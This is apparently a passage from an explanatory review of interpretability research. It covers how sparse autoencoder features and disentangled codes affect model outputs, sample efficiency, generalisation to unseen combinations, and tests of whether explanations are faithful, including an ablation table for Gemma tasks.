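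Hoang and colleagues studied how a feature's effects vary across contexts. They removed a feature from many prompts, recorded how the logits changed each time, and measured the average cosine similarity between these changes, which is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Consistent effects were rare in all three types of SAE they tested.

Removing a feature that helps the model copy a word makes the copied word less likely, but that word differs from prompt to prompt, so no fixed direction in the output can represent "copying". Features for facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects, though these usually covered several directions too. A one-to-one match between codes and concepts would not solve this, because some of the things a model represents are operations rather than values that can go up or down.

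### Learning from fewer examples

The older claim, that disentanglement reduces the need for labelled data, has been tested mostly on small image encoders. In a large study, Locatello and colleagues trained logistic regressions and boosted trees to predict the factors from the codes, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores often allowed more accurate predictions, but they were not reliably more efficient.

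This ratio is a strict test because an encoder can be more accurate at every sample size without scoring higher. For example, an encoder with accuracies of 40% and 80% at two sample sizes has an efficiency of 0.5, and so does one with 50% and 100%. The task also required only reading out the factors, which may be too easy to reveal an advantage in tasks that combine them.

In 2019, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues tried a harder task, using puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In this intelligence test, people choose the picture that completes a grid by working out which factors stay constant along a row. The researchers trained 3,600 reasoning networks on codes from 360 encoders that had been trained without labels. Networks using more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer examples.

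Ruiqian Nai and colleagues disputed the explanation at the AAAI conference in 2024. They found that informativeness, which tends to be higher in disentangled encoders, was the better predictor of success on such puzzles. They also rotated the codes of well-separated encoders, which mixes the factors without losing information, and this hardly affected the reasoning networks. The rotation is stronger evidence than correlations across encoders, which cannot be used to distinguish the effect of separation from that of information.

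Theory suggests that both results could be right for different learners. Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner that treats all rotations of its inputs alike can need examples in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, while logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of that number. The penalty helps because it favours solutions that use few codes, which exist only if the codes line up with the factors. Mueller and colleagues cite a related 2023 proof by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues that disentangled codes allow the best predictions from sparse predictors.

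A large reasoning network can learn to undo a rotation of the codes in its first layer, and with enough training puzzles, having to do so does little harm to its performance. Separating the factors should matter more when labels are scarce, the task depends on only a few of many factors, and the learner is biased toward sparse solutions. The usual benchmarks have only five to seven factors and about ten codes, so they are unlikely to show much of this advantage.

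### Unfamiliar combinations

Separated codes might also help a model handle combinations absent from its training data. An encoder trained on large dark circles and small light ones could, in principle, represent a large light circle by combining two familiar values. Mahon and colleagues' results support this idea, since encoders that scored higher on SNC and NK also tended to do better on combinations of shape and size left out of training.

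However, Nai and colleagues' objection also applies here, because SNC measures information as well as separation. An encoder that represents shape poorly will do badly on both SNC and the new combinations. Rotating the codes of the best encoders before training the classifier would show whether separation matters.

In 2021, Milton Montero and colleagues found that disentanglement did little to help models handle new combinations of factors. They trained several kinds of VAE on images that left out some combinations, then tested whether the models could reconstruct images with the missing ones. The models succeeded only in the easier cases, however disentangled their codes were. The result was the same when they gave a decoder the true factors as its codes, which are perfectly separated by definition.

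The result of that last experiment is hard to dismiss. If a decoder has never drawn a heart on the right-hand side of an image, there is no reason to expect it to draw one correctly just because it receives "heart" and "right" as separate numbers. Mahon and colleagues tested classifiers, which have to recognise a combination rather than draw it, so the two findings may not conflict. But even with good codes, the network that uses them still has to generalise.

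### Whether an explanation describes the model

People also use discovered concepts to explain a model without changing it. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model relies on. A common test is to remove the named concepts and see whether the model's answers change.

If an evaluator removes a feature from an SAE's reconstruction and compares the result with the original activation, the SAE's own errors count as effects of the feature. Huang and colleagues warn that an SAE describes the model less faithfully as its reconstruction error grows. In their study of logits, Hoang and colleagues avoid counting the SAE's errors by comparing two reconstructions that differ only in the feature. When measuring accuracy, they add the original error back after removing the features.

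They also compared the damage with the damage from removing other features. They removed all the features that were active in at least 90% of a task's prompts, at the final position of each prompt. In each of 20 controls, they instead removed the same number of other features with similar activity. The model had answered every test prompt correctly before the removal.

| Task | SAE | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Average of controls |
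|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying a word from earlier in the prompt | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| copying a word from earlier in the prompt | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| finding the label that goes with certain words | ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| finding the label that goes with certain words | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |

The nine TopK features convincingly explain part of how Gemma finds the label, since removing nine similarly active features instead makes little difference. The five ReLU features explain copying poorly, because the model still copies correctly 95.7% of the time without them. Both drops in performance are statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but almost any real effect would be significant with tens of thousands of prompts. The size of the drop relative to the controls is a much better guide to whether the explanation is faithful.
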